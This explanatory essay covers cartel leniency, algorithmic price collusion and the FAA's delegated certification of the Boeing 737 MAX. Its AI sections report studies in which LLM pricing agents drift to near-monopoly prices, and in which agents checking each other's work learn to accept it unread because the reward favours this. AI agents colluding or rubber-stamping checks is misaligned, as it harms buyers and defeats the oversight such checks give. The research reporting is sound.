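The result depends on a single reform in one country, so anything else that changed American cartel enforcement around then could have affected it. The lysine case, for example, did not result from a leniency application, and it encouraged prosecutors to pursue other international cartels. Other research gives weaker support. Brenner (2009) found no evidence that the European Commission's first leniency programme, introduced in 1996, made collusion harder, although his data ended in 2003, soon after a major revision of the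 programme. Among American cartels prosecuted between 1961 and 2013, the stronger leniency policy had no significant effect on how often they broke up, though there were signs that fewer formed.

### Fewer confessions

The number of companies seeking leniency has fallen since the mid-2010s, though not steadily. The OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, collects figures from competition authorities worldwide, but its leniency series excludes the United States. Judging by its annual growth rates, applications fell by nearly two-thirds between 2015 and 2020, with the steepest drop, 46 per cent, in the first year of the pandemic. They more than doubled by 2023, when OECD (2025) counted 383, the most since 2016, but fell by a fifth in 2024.

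Part of the decline may be good news, if earlier cases deterred companies from colluding. The OECD also lists less welcome explanations. Authorities that came to rely on confessions may have put less effort into finding cartels themselves, which gave companies less reason to confess. A member of an international cartel may have to apply for leniency in several countries, with no guarantee of the same treatment in each. The threat of prison may also have made colluders more careful to prevent defections.

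Victims' lawsuits are another possible cause. Leniency spares a company the fine, but its customers can still sue. If the fine would be 100 and the damages 150, a company that confesses pays 150 for certain, while one that stays silent with a one-in-ten chance of being caught expects to pay 25. According to an article from PYMNTS, a business publisher, leniency applications fell faster in several places that had recently made such lawsuits easier. But applications also fell sharply in the United States, where victims have been suing cartels for decades, so the lawsuits cannot be the whole explanation.

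Leniency applicants started 11 per cent of antitrust enforcement actions in 2025, according to the *Global antitrust enforcement report* (2026), a law firm's survey. Complaints led to 32 per cent, the authorities opened 25 per cent on their own initiative, and the origin of 29 per cent was unknown. The survey covers other offences as well as cartels, so the 11 per cent figure understates how much cartel enforcement depends on confessions.

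Individual whistleblowers accounted for only 3 per cent. Spagnolo discusses proposals to pay the first cartel member or manager who produces hard evidence of an undetected cartel. Such a reward could appeal to an employee even while the cartel was profitable, because most of the profits go to his employer.

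## Pricing programs that learn not to compete

A leniency programme works only if someone inside the cartel has something to confess. When sellers let software set their prices, there may be no such person. Each company can instruct its program to maximise profit, never contact a rival, and still end up charging close to a cartel's price.

Software easily meets the condition that made the lysine producers' bargain worth keeping, because a program can read a rival's posted price within seconds and respond within minutes. It is harder to explain how two programs would arrive at high prices when nobody proposes them.

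### A table of 3,375 numbers

*Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion* (Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues, 2020) simulates a market with two sellers of slightly different products, each costing 1 to make. If each seller chose its best price given the other's, both would charge about 1.47. A single owner of both products would charge about 1.93. A program sets each seller's price, choosing in every round from 15 prices that range from just below 1.47 to just above 1.93. It observes both sellers' prices but stores only those from the previous round.

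The programs use *Q-learning*, a method that keeps a table of estimates. There are 225 possible pairs of previous prices and 15 prices to choose from, which makes 3,375 entries. Each entry estimates the total profit, now and later, from charging a particular price after a particular pair. After each round the program corrects the entry it has just used:

new estimate = (1 − α) × old estimate + α × (profit this round + δ × best estimate for the next round).

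Here α is the weight given to new information, 0.15 in the main experiment, and δ is the discount factor, 0.95. If the old estimate is 5.00, the round earns 0.30, and the best entry for the next situation is 5.40, then the new estimate is 0.85 × 5.00 + 0.15 × (0.30 + 0.95 × 5.40), or about 5.06.

The last term lets retaliation affect the estimates in the table. If undercutting earns a good profit at once but the rival usually responds with a low price, the next round usually starts from a pair of low prices, where even the best estimate is poor. The program therefore lowers its estimate for undercutting, without needing any theory of what its rival is doing.

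To fill in the table, a program has to try prices that look bad. At first it always picks its price at random. After 100,000 rounds it does so about two times in three, and after a million rounds about one time in fifty.

Calvano and colleagues found that the programs, once their behaviour had settled, captured 70 to 90 per cent of the gap between competitive and monopoly profits. This held across a wide range of learning settings.

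| Market | Share of the possible extra profit captured |
|---|---|
| Two equal sellers | 85% |
| Three sellers | 64% |
| Four sellers | 56% |
| Two sellers, demand varying at random (larger shocks) | 70% |
| Two sellers, one with a quarter of the other's costs | 71% |
| Two sellers, discount factor cut to 0.35 | 16% |

High prices alone don't prove collusion, because a program that has learned badly might overcharge by mistake. In an earlier simulation by Waltman and Kaymak (2008), programs held back output even when they had no memory and so could not have punished a rival. Calvano and colleagues therefore forced one program in each pair that had settled on high prices to cut its price for a single round. When both had been charging 1.78, the other program cut its own price to about 1.54, whatever the size of the first cut. Prices then climbed back, in most cases within five to seven rounds.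 The forced cut reduced the long-run profit of the program that made it by 3 to 4 per cent on average, and more than 95 per cent of these cuts were unprofitable. When Calvano and colleagues' programs had no memory of past prices, they priced almost competitively.

This is tacit collusion in the full sense. The punishment is milder than the permanent price war of the textbook model. No pair learned that strategy, because one program's random experiments would soon have set off the war and trapped both programs in it. The threat of punishment is also more credible than ADM's threats to flood the lysine market, because a program with a settled table looks up its response regardless of what a price war would cost.

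### Eight years of practice

Under typical settings the programs took about 850,000 rounds to settle. For a shop that changed its price once a day, that would take more than 2,300 years. At one change every five minutes it would take eight years, and few businesses would accept that, because the program would be charging random prices for much of the time.

Calvano and colleagues accept that the time scale is an open problem. They chose slow learners to find out what such programs learn eventually, and they note that prices start to rise long before the programs settle on a strategy. A company could also train its program in a simulated market before using it on customers. But the program would then face rivals it had not trained with, and Eschenbaum, Mellgren and Zahn (2022) found that collusion between Q-learning programs breaks down when this happens, because each program has fitted its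 strategy to the rival it trained with.

The results also depend on what information the programs start with. Asker, Fershtman and Pakes (2023) found that including the fact that customers buy less when prices rise can change the outcome substantially. So although the simulation is good evidence that programs can learn to collude without instruction, we can infer little from it about how often real ones do.

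### Petrol stations in Germany

The best field evidence comes from German petrol stations, which must report every price change to a public database. Pricing software became widely available to them in 2017, but no public record shows which stations bought it. In *Algorithmic Pricing and Competition*, Assad, Clark, Ershov and Xu (2024) inferred adoption from abrupt changes in how often a station changed its price, how large its price changes were, and how fast it responded to a nearby rival. They counted a station as an adopter if at least two of these measures jumped at about the same time.

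Stations that adopt software might differ from the rest in other ways. For example, a station expecting a good year might be more willing to pay for it. The economists therefore used adoption across a station's brand to predict adoption at the station itself, reasoning that head office's decision depends little on conditions at any one station.

Stations with no local competitor did not raise their margins after adopting the software. If it had only been better at judging what drivers would pay, these stations should have gained too. In markets with two stations, margins stayed about the same when only one adopted the software but rose by more than a quarter when both did. Cooperation apparently did not develop between a program and a human manager. In an earlier version of the study, the rise began about a year after both stations had adopted, which would fit slow learning by the programs.

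Collusion is the most natural explanation for this pattern, but the data cannot confirm it. Nobody outside the companies saw the software, so the economists could not force a price cut and watch the response, as Calvano and colleagues had done. Two programs that match each other's prices within minutes might also keep margins high because their designers built them to match. If both stations in a town bought from one supplier, the supplier might be part of the explanation.

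### Language models as price setters

Before a large language model sets any prices, its developer has trained it on an enormous body of text and then to follow written instructions, so a shopkeeper can describe the job to it in words. In *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models* (2024, latest version August 2026), Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer put such models into the market that Calvano and colleagues had used. They mention that Delta, Virgin Atlantic and Alibaba's second-hand marketplace Xianyu have begun using generative AI in pricing.

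In the main experiment, two copies of OpenAI's GPT-4 set prices for 300 rounds. Each received both sellers' prices, and its own sales and profits, for the previous 100 rounds. It also wrote notes that it could read in the next round. The copies could not communicate, and nobody told them that the competitor was a computer.

Fish and colleagues instructed the model to seek the highest long-run profit, and ended the instructions in one of two ways. In the first version, they told it not to take actions that undermine profitability. In the second, they encouraged it to experiment and added that "pricing lower than your competitor will typically lead to more product sold". They ran each version 21 times, and both led to prices above the competitive price of 1.47. Prices averaged 1.69 with the second version and were considerably higher with the first, sometimes above even the monopoly price,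 with profits close to a monopolist's. Models given the first version answered correctly when asked whether a lower price sells more, so the added sentence gave the model no new information.

Fish and colleagues also tried telling the models in the second version that earlier profit is better than later profit, which should have weakened collusion. Prices again averaged 1.69, and the models wrote about price wars more often. In February 2026 they repeated the first version with GPT-5.2, a much more capable model, and prices averaged 1.79.

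The models write down their plans, so Fish and colleagues could look there for the reasons behind their prices. Of about 88,000 sentences, only 239 mentioned a price war, but 221 of those were closer in meaning to avoiding one than to starting one. To test whether such sentences affected prices, they rewound the simulations to an early round, replaced a model's plans with a sentence about avoiding a price war, and let it choose again. Prices rose by 0.039 on average, whereas sentences about undercutting lowered them by 0.038. These effects are real but small, less than a tenth of the difference between the competitive and monopoly prices.

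The evidence of punishment is weaker than for Q-learning. With the first version of the instructions, a rival's price cut of 10 cents was followed by a cut of about one cent in the next round. By the same estimates, even a permanent 10-cent cut would eventually lead to a cut of only about two cents, which would hardly deter a determined competitor. The models may be avoiding a price war that their rival would never start, in which case their prices are high partly by mistake. Buyers pay the same either way, but the remedy for a mistake is different, because one competitor willing to cut its prices could expose it and take the business.

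When one seller used the first version of the instructions and the other used the second, both charged more than the competitive price, but the second seller charged less than the first and earned more. A company that tries out instructions on a live market might therefore gradually move towards the more competitive ones.

Language models can also collude by dividing customers. In *Strategic Collusion of LLM Agents* (2024), Lin, Ojha and colleagues had models choose how much of several products to sell, and the models split the market between them without being told to. Keppo, Li and colleagues (2026) found limits to such cooperation. *Sticky Collusion* (Cahyono, 2026) reports that language models kept colluding when one was larger than the other, but not when the rival was a Q-learning program, and that adding sellers generally reduced collusion.

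### Making the models compete

*Mitigating Emergent Collusion in LLM Pricing Agents* (Garra, 2026) repeated the experiment with a cheaper Chinese model, DeepSeek-V3.1. The first version of the instructions again produced higher prices than the second, but the effect was weaker. Prices exceeded the monopoly price in only about 5 per cent of runs, and with the second version they averaged slightly below the competitive level. How much a language model colludes evidently depends on the model as well as its instructions.

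Garra then tried three interventions. The first added a warning that the market was under observation to the instructions. The second deducted expected damages from each seller's profit, calculated as the seller's accumulated overcharge multiplied by a chance of detection that rose with the average price. The models saw only the reduced profit. The third added another seller that picked random prices around 1.47. In the results below, 0 is the competitive price and 1 is the monopoly price.

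| Intervention | First version of the instructions | Second version |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.57 | −0.17 |
| Warning | 0.24 | −0.04 |
| Expected damages | 0.08 | −0.09 |
| Third seller | −0.37 | −0.57 |

Each figure averages only seven runs, and Garra calls the effects exploratory. Adding a third seller worked best, even after allowing for the lower benchmark with three competitors (about 1.38 instead of 1.47), but a regulator can't easily add a seller to a market. Damages would also be hard to calculate, because the regulator would have to know the competitive price, and therefore the sellers' costs and their customers' demand, which regulators usually don't know.

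### Removing the reward or the partner

Authorities normally discover collusion after it has formed. Cahyono tested what ends it at that stage, but with AI agents (programs that act on their own over many steps) that check each other's work instead of setting prices. Each of two agents decides whether a piece of code has a bug, then accepts or rejects the other's answer. The rules allow an agent to accept only after reading the complete log of the other's work. But messages are limited to 200 characters and the logs run to thousands, so an agent can follow the rules only by rejecting. An agent earns points for accepting a right answer or rejecting a wrong one, and since the other's answer is usually right, accepting usually earns points.

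Cahyono let pairs of agents play until there had been two episodes in which both accepted, saved 15 of these pairs for each of three models, and restarted each pair under different conditions. The study covers 1,325 runs.

| | GPT-6-Luna | DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both accept, reward continues | 83% | 100% | 100% |
| Both accept after learning that the reward has stopped | 56% | 100% | 97% |
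| Both accept, reward stopped and both memories wiped | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Remaining agent accepts, partner replaced and reward stopped | 73% | 99% | 56% |

Without the reward, the replacements never accepted. With the reward, collusion returned within five episodes in 15 of 30 runs for GPT-6-Luna, 15 of 15 for DeepSeek and 13 of 15 for Gemini. When both agents were fresh, they colluded that quickly in 2, 15 and 4 of 15 runs, respectively. Allowing complete logs through the channel worked at once, as the agents read them and rejected nearly all the faulty work that Cahyono planted.

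"Collusion" only partly describes this behaviour. An agent that keeps accepting while its new partner rejects everything isn't relying on the partner's favours. DeepSeek's agents barely changed their conduct, which suggests that each had learned a habit from the rewards. GPT-6-Luna's and Gemini's agents accepted less often with the new partner than with the old one, so they had been adjusting to each other to some extent.

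Cahyono also tried a small version of the pricing experiment with GPT-6-Luna. Three of five markets settled around the monopoly price and stayed there while both programs remained. After Cahyono replaced one program, both prices were in that range in only 9 of 30 rounds. Buyers did not benefit, because new programs started out charging even more. Cahyono concluded that the pilot was not a usable test, so nobody yet knows whether collusion on prices is equally persistent.

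*PROVE* (Luo, Fu and colleagues, 2026) tried to train the behaviour away in the same checking game. The researchers point out that accurate feedback causes the problem. If the other agent is right 87 per cent of the time, accepting blindly earns 8.7 points on average and rejecting earns 1.3. Penalising the acceptance of faulty work helps only if the penalty is large enough, and the size needed grows as the agents get better at their jobs. Their method ignores whether a blind guess turned out to be right. Without the log, accepting scores −1 and rejecting scores 0. With the log, a correct verdict scores +1 and a wrong one −1. Training Qwen3.6-27B, an open model, this way cut the share of episodes in which both agents accepted without evidence from 65.0 to 1.0 per cent, with no detectable loss in the agents' performance on their own tasks.

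This would be hard to copy in a market, because a simple text comparison can show whether a log arrived but not whether a price is competitive. Anyone training a pricing program this way would face the same difficulty as Garra's regulator.

### Sharing a program and sharing nothing

American antitrust law prohibits agreements that restrain trade, so it matters how the software came to raise prices. The case is easier when rivals feed private data to one program. RealPage, a Texas company, sells software that recommends rents for apartments. In August 2024 the Department of Justice and eight states sued it, alleging that competing landlords gave it confidential information about their rents and leases, which it used to advise all of them. RealPage's alleged role resembles that of Kanji Mimoto at Ajinomoto, who received the lysine producers' monthly sales figures by telephone, except that RealPage's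 software also recommended prices.

RealPage agreed to settle with the U.S. Justice Department in November 2025. Under the proposed terms, its software may not use rivals' private data when it recommends a rent, and any private data used to train it must be at least a year old. RealPage also accepted a court-appointed monitor, but it paid no fine and admitted no wrongdoing. In separate lawsuits by tenants, landlords had by then agreed to pay more than $141 million.

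Competitors do not break federal antitrust law just by sharing a supplier. In August 2025 a federal appeals court, in *Gibson v. Cendyn*, rejected a claim against Las Vegas hotels that had licensed the same pricing software. The guests who sued had given up their claim that the hotels conspired with one another, and the software did not pass confidential information among the hotels.

Two states have gone further. New York's law, in force since December 2025, forbids landlords to set rents using software that gathers data from two or more landlords and recommends what to charge. It covers public data too, and a tenant's lawyer does not have to prove that the landlords agreed on anything. RealPage challenged it in federal court on free-speech grounds. California's AB 325, in force since January 2026, covers every industry. It forbids using or distributing a shared pricing algorithm as part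 of an anticompetitive agreement, or coercing anyone to adopt the price that such an algorithm recommends. It also makes lawsuits easier to start, because a complaint no longer has to include facts that tend to rule out independent action.

Most of this would not apply to the programs that Calvano and colleagues and Fish and colleagues studied. Two shops that each use the same language model to read the other's public prices might well be using a shared algorithm under AB 325, but they would not be violating the law without an agreement or coercion. New York's law could apply to them only if they were landlords. Daniel Glad, a Justice Department official responsible for criminal antitrust enforcement, warned companies in May 2026 that "'The model did it' is not compliance." His warning was about how companies supervise their software, and it does not make parallel pricing an agreement.

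Regulating the instructions would be difficult too. The instructions that led GPT-4 to near-monopoly profits were only to maximise profit and avoid undermining it, which any owner might say to a new employee. A careful owner also could not discover the risk of collusion by asking the model. When Fish and colleagues asked ChatGPT whether it would lead a seller into collusion, it replied that it would not.

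## The Federal Aviation Administration and Boeing

Aviation regulators often have to rely on the word of the manufacturers they oversee, because the people who best understand a new airliner work for the company that makes it. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) has let some of these employees do approval work on its behalf for more than fifty years. It approved Boeing's 737 MAX under this system in March 2017. Two of the aircraft crashed, in October 2018 and March 2019, killing 346 people.

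The fullest account is the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure's *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020), which draws on about 600,000 pages of records. It blames both Boeing and the FAA, and attributes the FAA's failings to "regulatory capture". The committee's Democratic staff wrote it, and Republican members called it "partisan", according to Airline Weekly's *737 MAX Accidents 'Horrific Culmination' of Boeing, FAA Missteps, House Says*. The report's evidence is stronger than its conclusion about regulatory capture, because much of the evidence concerns things the FAA did not know.

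### Boeing employees who worked for the regulator

A new airliner needs a *type certificate*, the FAA's confirmation that the design meets its safety rules. The manufacturer must show that the design complies, and the FAA decides whether it does. The law lets the FAA delegate parts of that decision. Under a scheme adopted in 2005, the FAA authorises a whole company, which then picks employees to do the work. Boeing had about 1,500 of these *authorized representatives*, who judged designs and test results on the FAA's behalf while Boeing managed and paid them.

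The public relies on the FAA to restrain Boeing, and under this arrangement the FAA relies on Boeing's employees to tell it when that is necessary. Boeing supervises those employees every day, whereas Gujarat's plants chose and paid their auditors but did not supervise them daily.

The FAA used to appoint individual engineers, who dealt directly with a contact at the agency. One engineer who had served under both systems told The Seattle Times that the earlier appointees expected to lose their livelihoods if they did not decide as the FAA would. In Becker and Stigler's terms, they had a valuable job that the regulator could take away. The new system put Boeing managers between the representatives and the FAA's specialists, partly to keep the specialists from being overwhelmed with questions.

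The Joint Authorities Technical Review, an international panel that the FAA commissioned after the crashes, counted only 24 engineers in the office that oversaw Boeing, six of them senior. That is about one engineer for every 62 representatives.

In November 2016, Boeing surveyed its representatives. Of those who replied, 39 per cent perceived "undue pressure" and 29 per cent worried about what would happen if they reported it. A whistleblower gave the results to the committee. The MAX programme's two leaders told investigators they had known about the survey but did not consider pressure a significant problem. People who feel pressure do not always give in to it, and those with complaints may have been more likely to reply. Even so, a representative who is afraid to report pressure from a manager will probably also hesitate to report problems with that manager's aircraft.

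### MCAS, from design to approval

Boeing developed the MAX to compete with Airbus's A320neo. The MAX's engines were larger than those of earlier 737s and sat differently on the wing, which made the aircraft less stable in some conditions. To compensate, Boeing added software called the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS), which pushed the nose down when a sensor showed it pointing too high. The aircraft had two such sensors, but MCAS used only one at a time, so a single faulty sensor could make it push the nose down in normal flight, and do it again after the pilots had corrected it.

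Boeing had a financial reason to make the software seem unremarkable. In 2011 it promised Southwest Airlines a discount of at least $1 million on every MAX if the FAA required pilots of the previous 737 to train in a simulator. By 2017 Southwest had firm orders for 200 MAXs and options on 191 more, so a simulator requirement could have cost Boeing between $200 million and nearly $400 million.

In November 2012 a Boeing test pilot in a simulator took more than ten seconds to respond when MCAS activated by mistake, and he judged the result "catastrophic". FAA guidance tells engineers to assume that pilots will respond within four seconds. Boeing recorded the ten-second result in at least six internal documents. At least four authorized representatives knew about it. No rule required them to tell the FAA, and the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure found no evidence that any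 of them did.

At a meeting in June 2013, Boeing employees agreed to describe MCAS to outsiders as an addition to an existing system called Speed Trim. According to the minutes, presenting it as a new function might have a "greater certification and training impact". An authorized representative concurred. In 2015 a representative asked colleagues whether MCAS was vulnerable to the failure of a single sensor, but Boeing kept the design.

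In March 2016 the programme's leaders approved a redesign that gave MCAS more power to move the aircraft's tail surface at low speed. One of them, the chief project engineer Michael Teal, later told investigators that he had not known at the time that MCAS relied on one sensor, that it could activate repeatedly, or that a test pilot had struggled with it. Within hours of the approval, Boeing's chief technical pilot, Mark Forkner, asked the FAA to let Boeing remove MCAS from the pilots' manual. The FAA officials who agreed did not learn about the redesign until after the first crash. The committee could not establish whether anyone at Boeing had coordinated the redesign with the request.

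That June, after a test flight in which MCAS had worked against the pilot, a representative raised concerns about this and about false sensor readings. Boeing's test pilots dismissed his concerns, and he did not take them to the FAA.

The FAA handed much of the approval work to Boeing. In 2013 it delegated 28 of the project's 87 certification tasks, and by November 2016 it had delegated 79 of 91. The Joint Authorities Technical Review found that the FAA had at first kept the safety documents on MCAS for its own staff but later delegated those too. The panel thought that FAA specialists who knew the details would probably have noticed that MCAS could overpower the pilots' other controls.

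The FAA decided that pilots of the previous 737 could learn to fly the MAX from a computer course lasting about two hours. Boeing gave its technical pilots an award for their part in this.

Boeing's representatives also did not disclose a broken alert. The MAX was supposed to alert pilots when its two sensors disagreed, but the alert did not work on more than 80 per cent of the aircraft. Boeing discovered this in August 2017, and a representative agreed to postpone the repair until 2020. Boeing kept delivering the aircraft and told neither the airlines nor the FAA until after the first crash.

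### Between the crashes

On 29 October 2018 a faulty sensor on Lion Air flight 610 set off MCAS more than 20 times in 13 minutes, and the aircraft crashed into the Java Sea with 189 people on board. The FAA deleted a mention of MCAS from its draft warning to airlines. In December its analysts estimated that, without a fix, the MAX fleet could suffer 15 more fatal crashes over its lifetime. The FAA let the MAX keep flying while Boeing rewrote the software. On 10 March 2019 Ethiopian Airlines flight 302 crashed in much the same way, killing 157.

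The decision to keep flying may have seemed reasonable at the time, though it looks indefensible in hindsight. Fifteen crashes over, for example, thirty years of service would average one every two years, and the fleet was still small. Officials might have thought the risk over a few months was low enough to accept.

The Transportation Department's inspector general found in *Weaknesses in FAA's Certification and Delegation Processes Hindered Its Oversight* (2021) that Boeing and the FAA had followed the established approval process, but that the FAA did not fully understand Boeing's safety assessments of MCAS until after the first crash. Most of the proof about MCAS never left Boeing, whereas a colluding auditor in Tirole's model has the proof and withholds it.

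### Managers against specialists

The FAA knew much more in two other disputes, where its managers overruled its own technical staff and sided with Boeing. In one, the staff feared that debris from a bursting engine could cut the MAX's rudder cable. The other was about lightning protection on Boeing's 787 Dreamliner.

These cases fit the idea of a compliant regulator better than MCAS does, because the specialists had found a problem and their superiors set the finding aside. The non-profit MITRE Corporation surveyed the FAA's safety staff between October 2019 and February 2020, and the results suggest that many employees believed this happened often. In the branch that certifies aircraft, 56 per cent of respondents thought that outside pressure interfered with safety decisions. One compared meetings with Boeing to going "to a knife fight with Nerf weapons". Another complained that companies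 "just keep going up the chain until they get the answers they want".

Only a quarter of the staff responded, and they did so after two crashes had disgraced the agency. Of those who responded, 71 per cent said their front-line manager supported safety. Managers may also have good reasons to overrule specialists, who are not usually responsible for weighing an unlikely danger against the cost of a redesign.

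The FAA was not always lenient. By 2015 it had 13 enforcement investigations open against Boeing, over problems such as tools left inside aircraft and subcontractors' falsified records. But it settled them all for $12 million and the threat of $24 million more. Boeing's gross profits from 2010 to 2015, when most of the violations occurred, exceeded $80 billion, so the initial payment was about 0.015% of those profits.

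### Three theories of capture

The best-known theory of capture comes from the economist George Stigler, who argued in *The Theory of Economic Regulation* (1971) that industries usually acquire regulation for themselves and shape it to their own benefit. They want subsidies, barriers to new competitors, control over substitutes and complements for their products, and help with fixing prices. Politicians supply these in return for votes and money. The public loses because each person has little at stake. A rule that transfers $100 million from 100 million travellers to one company costs each traveller a dollar, which is too little for most people to fight over.

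Boeing had a concentrated interest in quick approvals, and it helped shape the policy. In 2012 a committee that the FAA had set up at Congress's direction recommended improving and expanding delegation. Its two chairs were Ali Bahrami, an FAA manager who later worked for the industry's trade association before returning to run aviation safety at the agency, and Christine Thompson of Boeing. But the companies in Stigler's theory seek more regulation, to keep rivals out, while Boeing wanted less. Lax regulation also ended up hurting the company, whose losses Levin (2020) put in the billions of dollars in *Boeing crashes were the “horrific culmination” of multiple mistakes, House report says*.

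Jean-Jacques Laffont and Jean Tirole offered a more exact theory in *The Politics of Government Decision-Making* (1991), which applies Tirole's model of the manager and the auditor to government. Congress is the principal, a regulatory agency is the monitor and a company with private knowledge of its costs is the agent. As in the earlier model, the monitor's reward for proof of low costs has to match what the agent would give to hide it. If hiding the proof is worth *R* to the company, and the company has to spend 1 + λ dollars to give officials a benefit worth one dollar, the reward must be at least

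*R*/(1 + λ).

Congress can also shrink *R*. A company with a fixed price keeps every dollar it saves, so a secret about its costs is worth a lot. If the government covers half of those costs, the company keeps only 50 cents of each dollar saved. With λ at 0.25, halving *R* from 100 to 50 cuts the necessary reward from 80 to 40, but the company has less reason to be efficient. Laffont and Tirole concluded that the threat of capture leads governments to use these weaker incentives, and that interest groups have the most power when they benefit from keeping Congress uninformed.

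For MCAS, this theory describes Boeing's representatives better than it describes the FAA, because the representatives had information to hide, such as the ten-second test, and the FAA mostly did not. Nobody has shown that Boeing paid them for their silence. They earned the same salary whether or not they spoke, had no duty to speak, and could expect trouble with their managers if they did. Since one training decision was worth hundreds of millions of dollars to Boeing, a modest reward for candour might not have been enough. Reducing Boeing's stake might have worked better, for example by forbidding manufacturers to promise discounts that depend on a regulator's ruling.

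James Kwak, a law professor, proposed that regulators can be captured without being paid. In *Cultural Capture and the Financial Crisis* (2014), he argued that they are more likely to adopt the views of three groups: people they see as part of their own group (identity), people they see as socially, economically or intellectually superior (status), and people in their social networks (relationships). Kwak was writing about bank supervisors, but all three influences could have operated at the FAA. Boeing's representatives were its own employees. The FAA's junior engineers dealt with colleagues who knew far more about the aircraft. Boeing's senior staff could also approach Bahrami directly, and one emailed him in January 2019 to arrange a call about Lion Air. Bahrami later told investigators he could not recall any conversation with Boeing about the MAX between the crashes.

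Kwak's theory is plausible here but hard to test. An official who defers to Boeing out of admiration behaves just like one who defers because Boeing is usually right. To tell them apart, a researcher would need to see the same official judge the same evidence from a less prestigious company.

### What would prove capture

Daniel Carpenter, a political scientist at Harvard, thinks that people allege capture far too readily. His *Detecting and Measuring Capture* (2014) sets out three things an accuser should have to show. The first is an account of the public interest that evidence could contradict, since otherwise "capture" just means a decision the accuser dislikes. The second is that policy shifted away from that interest and towards the industry's. The third is that the industry intended the shift and worked for it effectively enough to have plausibly caused a good part of it.

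The FAA's own policy meets the first requirement in the MCAS case. Under that policy, the agency was meant to delegate low-risk, familiar work and stay directly involved in anything new or critical to safety. The other two requirements are harder to meet, and whether they are met depends on the decision being examined.

| FAA decision | Did policy shift towards Boeing's interest? | Did Boeing cause the shift? |
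|---|---|---|
| Delegating the MCAS safety documents | Yes, because MCAS was new and critical | Probably in part, by playing down how new it was |
| Delegating more work in general | Unclear | In part, but Congress and short staffing also contributed |
| Overruling specialists on the rudder cable and lightning | Yes, if the specialists read the rules correctly | Probably, since the managers acted at Boeing's urging |

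The rise from 28 delegated tasks to 79 is weak evidence of collusion by itself. In 2018 four American manufacturers approved about 94 per cent of the certification work on their own aircraft, so the final share delegated on the MAX was not unusual.

The overruling of the specialists is therefore the strongest evidence of capture. But two disputes are a small sample, and Carpenter and his co-editor David Moss reserve the word for regulation that industry repeatedly diverts from the public interest. They distinguish strong capture, where the public would be better off without the regulation, from weak capture, where the regulation still does some good. American airlines had one passenger death in roughly 90 million flights from 2010 to 2018, so if Boeing had captured the FAA, the capture was weak.

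### Deception, and the end of the criminal case

In January 2021 federal prosecutors charged Boeing with conspiring to defraud the United States. They alleged that two of its technical pilots had misled the FAA group that decides on pilot training about how MCAS worked, so that the group left MCAS out of its report. On this account, Boeing deceived the FAA rather than colluding with it. Boeing admitted the facts and agreed to pay more than $2.5 billion, most of it compensation to airlines. Prosecutors agreed to drop the charge after three years if the company reformed.

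The deception charge has its own weaknesses. When prosecutors tried Forkner for fraud in 2022, his lawyers argued that Boeing's engineers had withheld information from him as well, and the jury acquitted him. Some of the failure was also correlated error. Boeing's engineers and the FAA's both assumed that pilots would respond within four seconds, so an honest FAA reviewer might have passed the same analysis. However, Boeing had a test result that contradicted the assumption.

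In May 2024 prosecutors decided that Boeing had broken the agreement by failing to build a proper compliance programme. Boeing agreed to plead guilty, but Judge Reed O'Connor rejected the deal that December, objecting partly to its process for choosing an outside monitor. In 2025 the Justice Department agreed not to prosecute if Boeing paid or invested a further $1.1 billion, including $445 million for the victims' families, many of whom opposed the arrangement. O'Connor criticised the new agreement but dismissed the case in November 2025, so Boeing was never convicted.

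### Could the FAA do the work itself?

*FAA Gives Boeing Back The Power To Declare New 737 MAX*, a post on the aviation blog View from the Wing, makes the practical case for delegation. The FAA has about 400 certification engineers, and Boeing has at least 40,000. Even if Congress multiplied the FAA's staff, the designers of a new system would still understand it best. Regulators in other countries delegate for the same reason.

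This is a good argument for using Boeing's engineers, but not for letting Boeing choose and manage them. The FAA also relied on company engineers before 2005, but it kept closer control of their appointments. In Faure-Grimaud and colleagues' model, a monitor who knows the agent's business perfectly is useless if the two can bargain freely, which suggests a further reason for caution.

Congress kept delegation but changed its terms in the Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act of December 2020. The FAA must now approve the engineers a manufacturer selects as representatives, and assign them agency advisers they can contact directly. Supervisors at the manufacturer who interfere with representatives' work face civil penalties. Manufacturers must tell the FAA about any system that moves the flight controls without a pilot's command. The FAA must also check the assumptions about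 pilots' behaviour before it delegates approval of critical design features.

Implementation of the Act was slow. Two months after it passed, the inspector general found that the FAA still lacked thorough oversight of Boeing's representatives and was short of engineers, according to Insurance Journal's *Federal Aviation Safety Oversight Remains Weak, Vulnerable, Says Watchdog* (2021). The chairman of the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure (2021) urged the FAA to implement the law "without delay". In February 2024 an expert panel created by the Act reported that Boeing had reorganised its representatives' unit to make interference harder, but that managers could still retaliate through pay and layoff rankings.

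### The door plug and the final signature

On 5 January 2024 a door plug, a panel that fills an unused exit, blew out of an Alaska Airlines 737 MAX 9 shortly after take-off from Portland, Oregon. Nobody died. Workers at Boeing's factory had opened the plug to allow a repair and closed it without its four retaining bolts, and nobody had recorded the work. The National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates accidents, blamed Boeing's training and supervision of its factory workers. It also faulted the FAA for failing to make Boeing correct repeated lapses of the same kind.

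This was a failure of manufacturing, whereas MCAS was a failure of design. The type certificate covers the design, but each finished aircraft also needs an *airworthiness certificate* confirming that it matches the approved design and is safe to fly. The FAA had stopped letting Boeing issue these certificates for the MAX in 2019 and for the 787 in 2022, so the FAA itself had certified the Alaska Airlines aircraft. Its independent inspector at the end of the line did not catch the missing bolts, because cabin panelling covered the place where they belonged and no paperwork showed that anyone had removed them.

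According to View from the Wing, FAA officials tried in August 2023 to return Boeing's signing authority, but the blowout halted the attempt. The inspector general later found that the officials had used no objective criteria. For the 787, they had relied on just three inspections.

The FAA was more careful when it began returning certification work to Boeing. In May 2025 it renewed Boeing's general authority to do delegated work for three years. From late September, Boeing and the FAA issued airworthiness certificates for some 737 MAX and 787 aircraft in alternate weeks. The FAA (2026) reported that the two sets of inspections produced comparable findings over eight months, and on 20 July 2026 Boeing regained the right to issue the certificates for every new 737 MAX and 787. The FAA still audits the factories and watches critical stages of assembly, and Boeing cannot approve the design of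 a new MAX model on its own.

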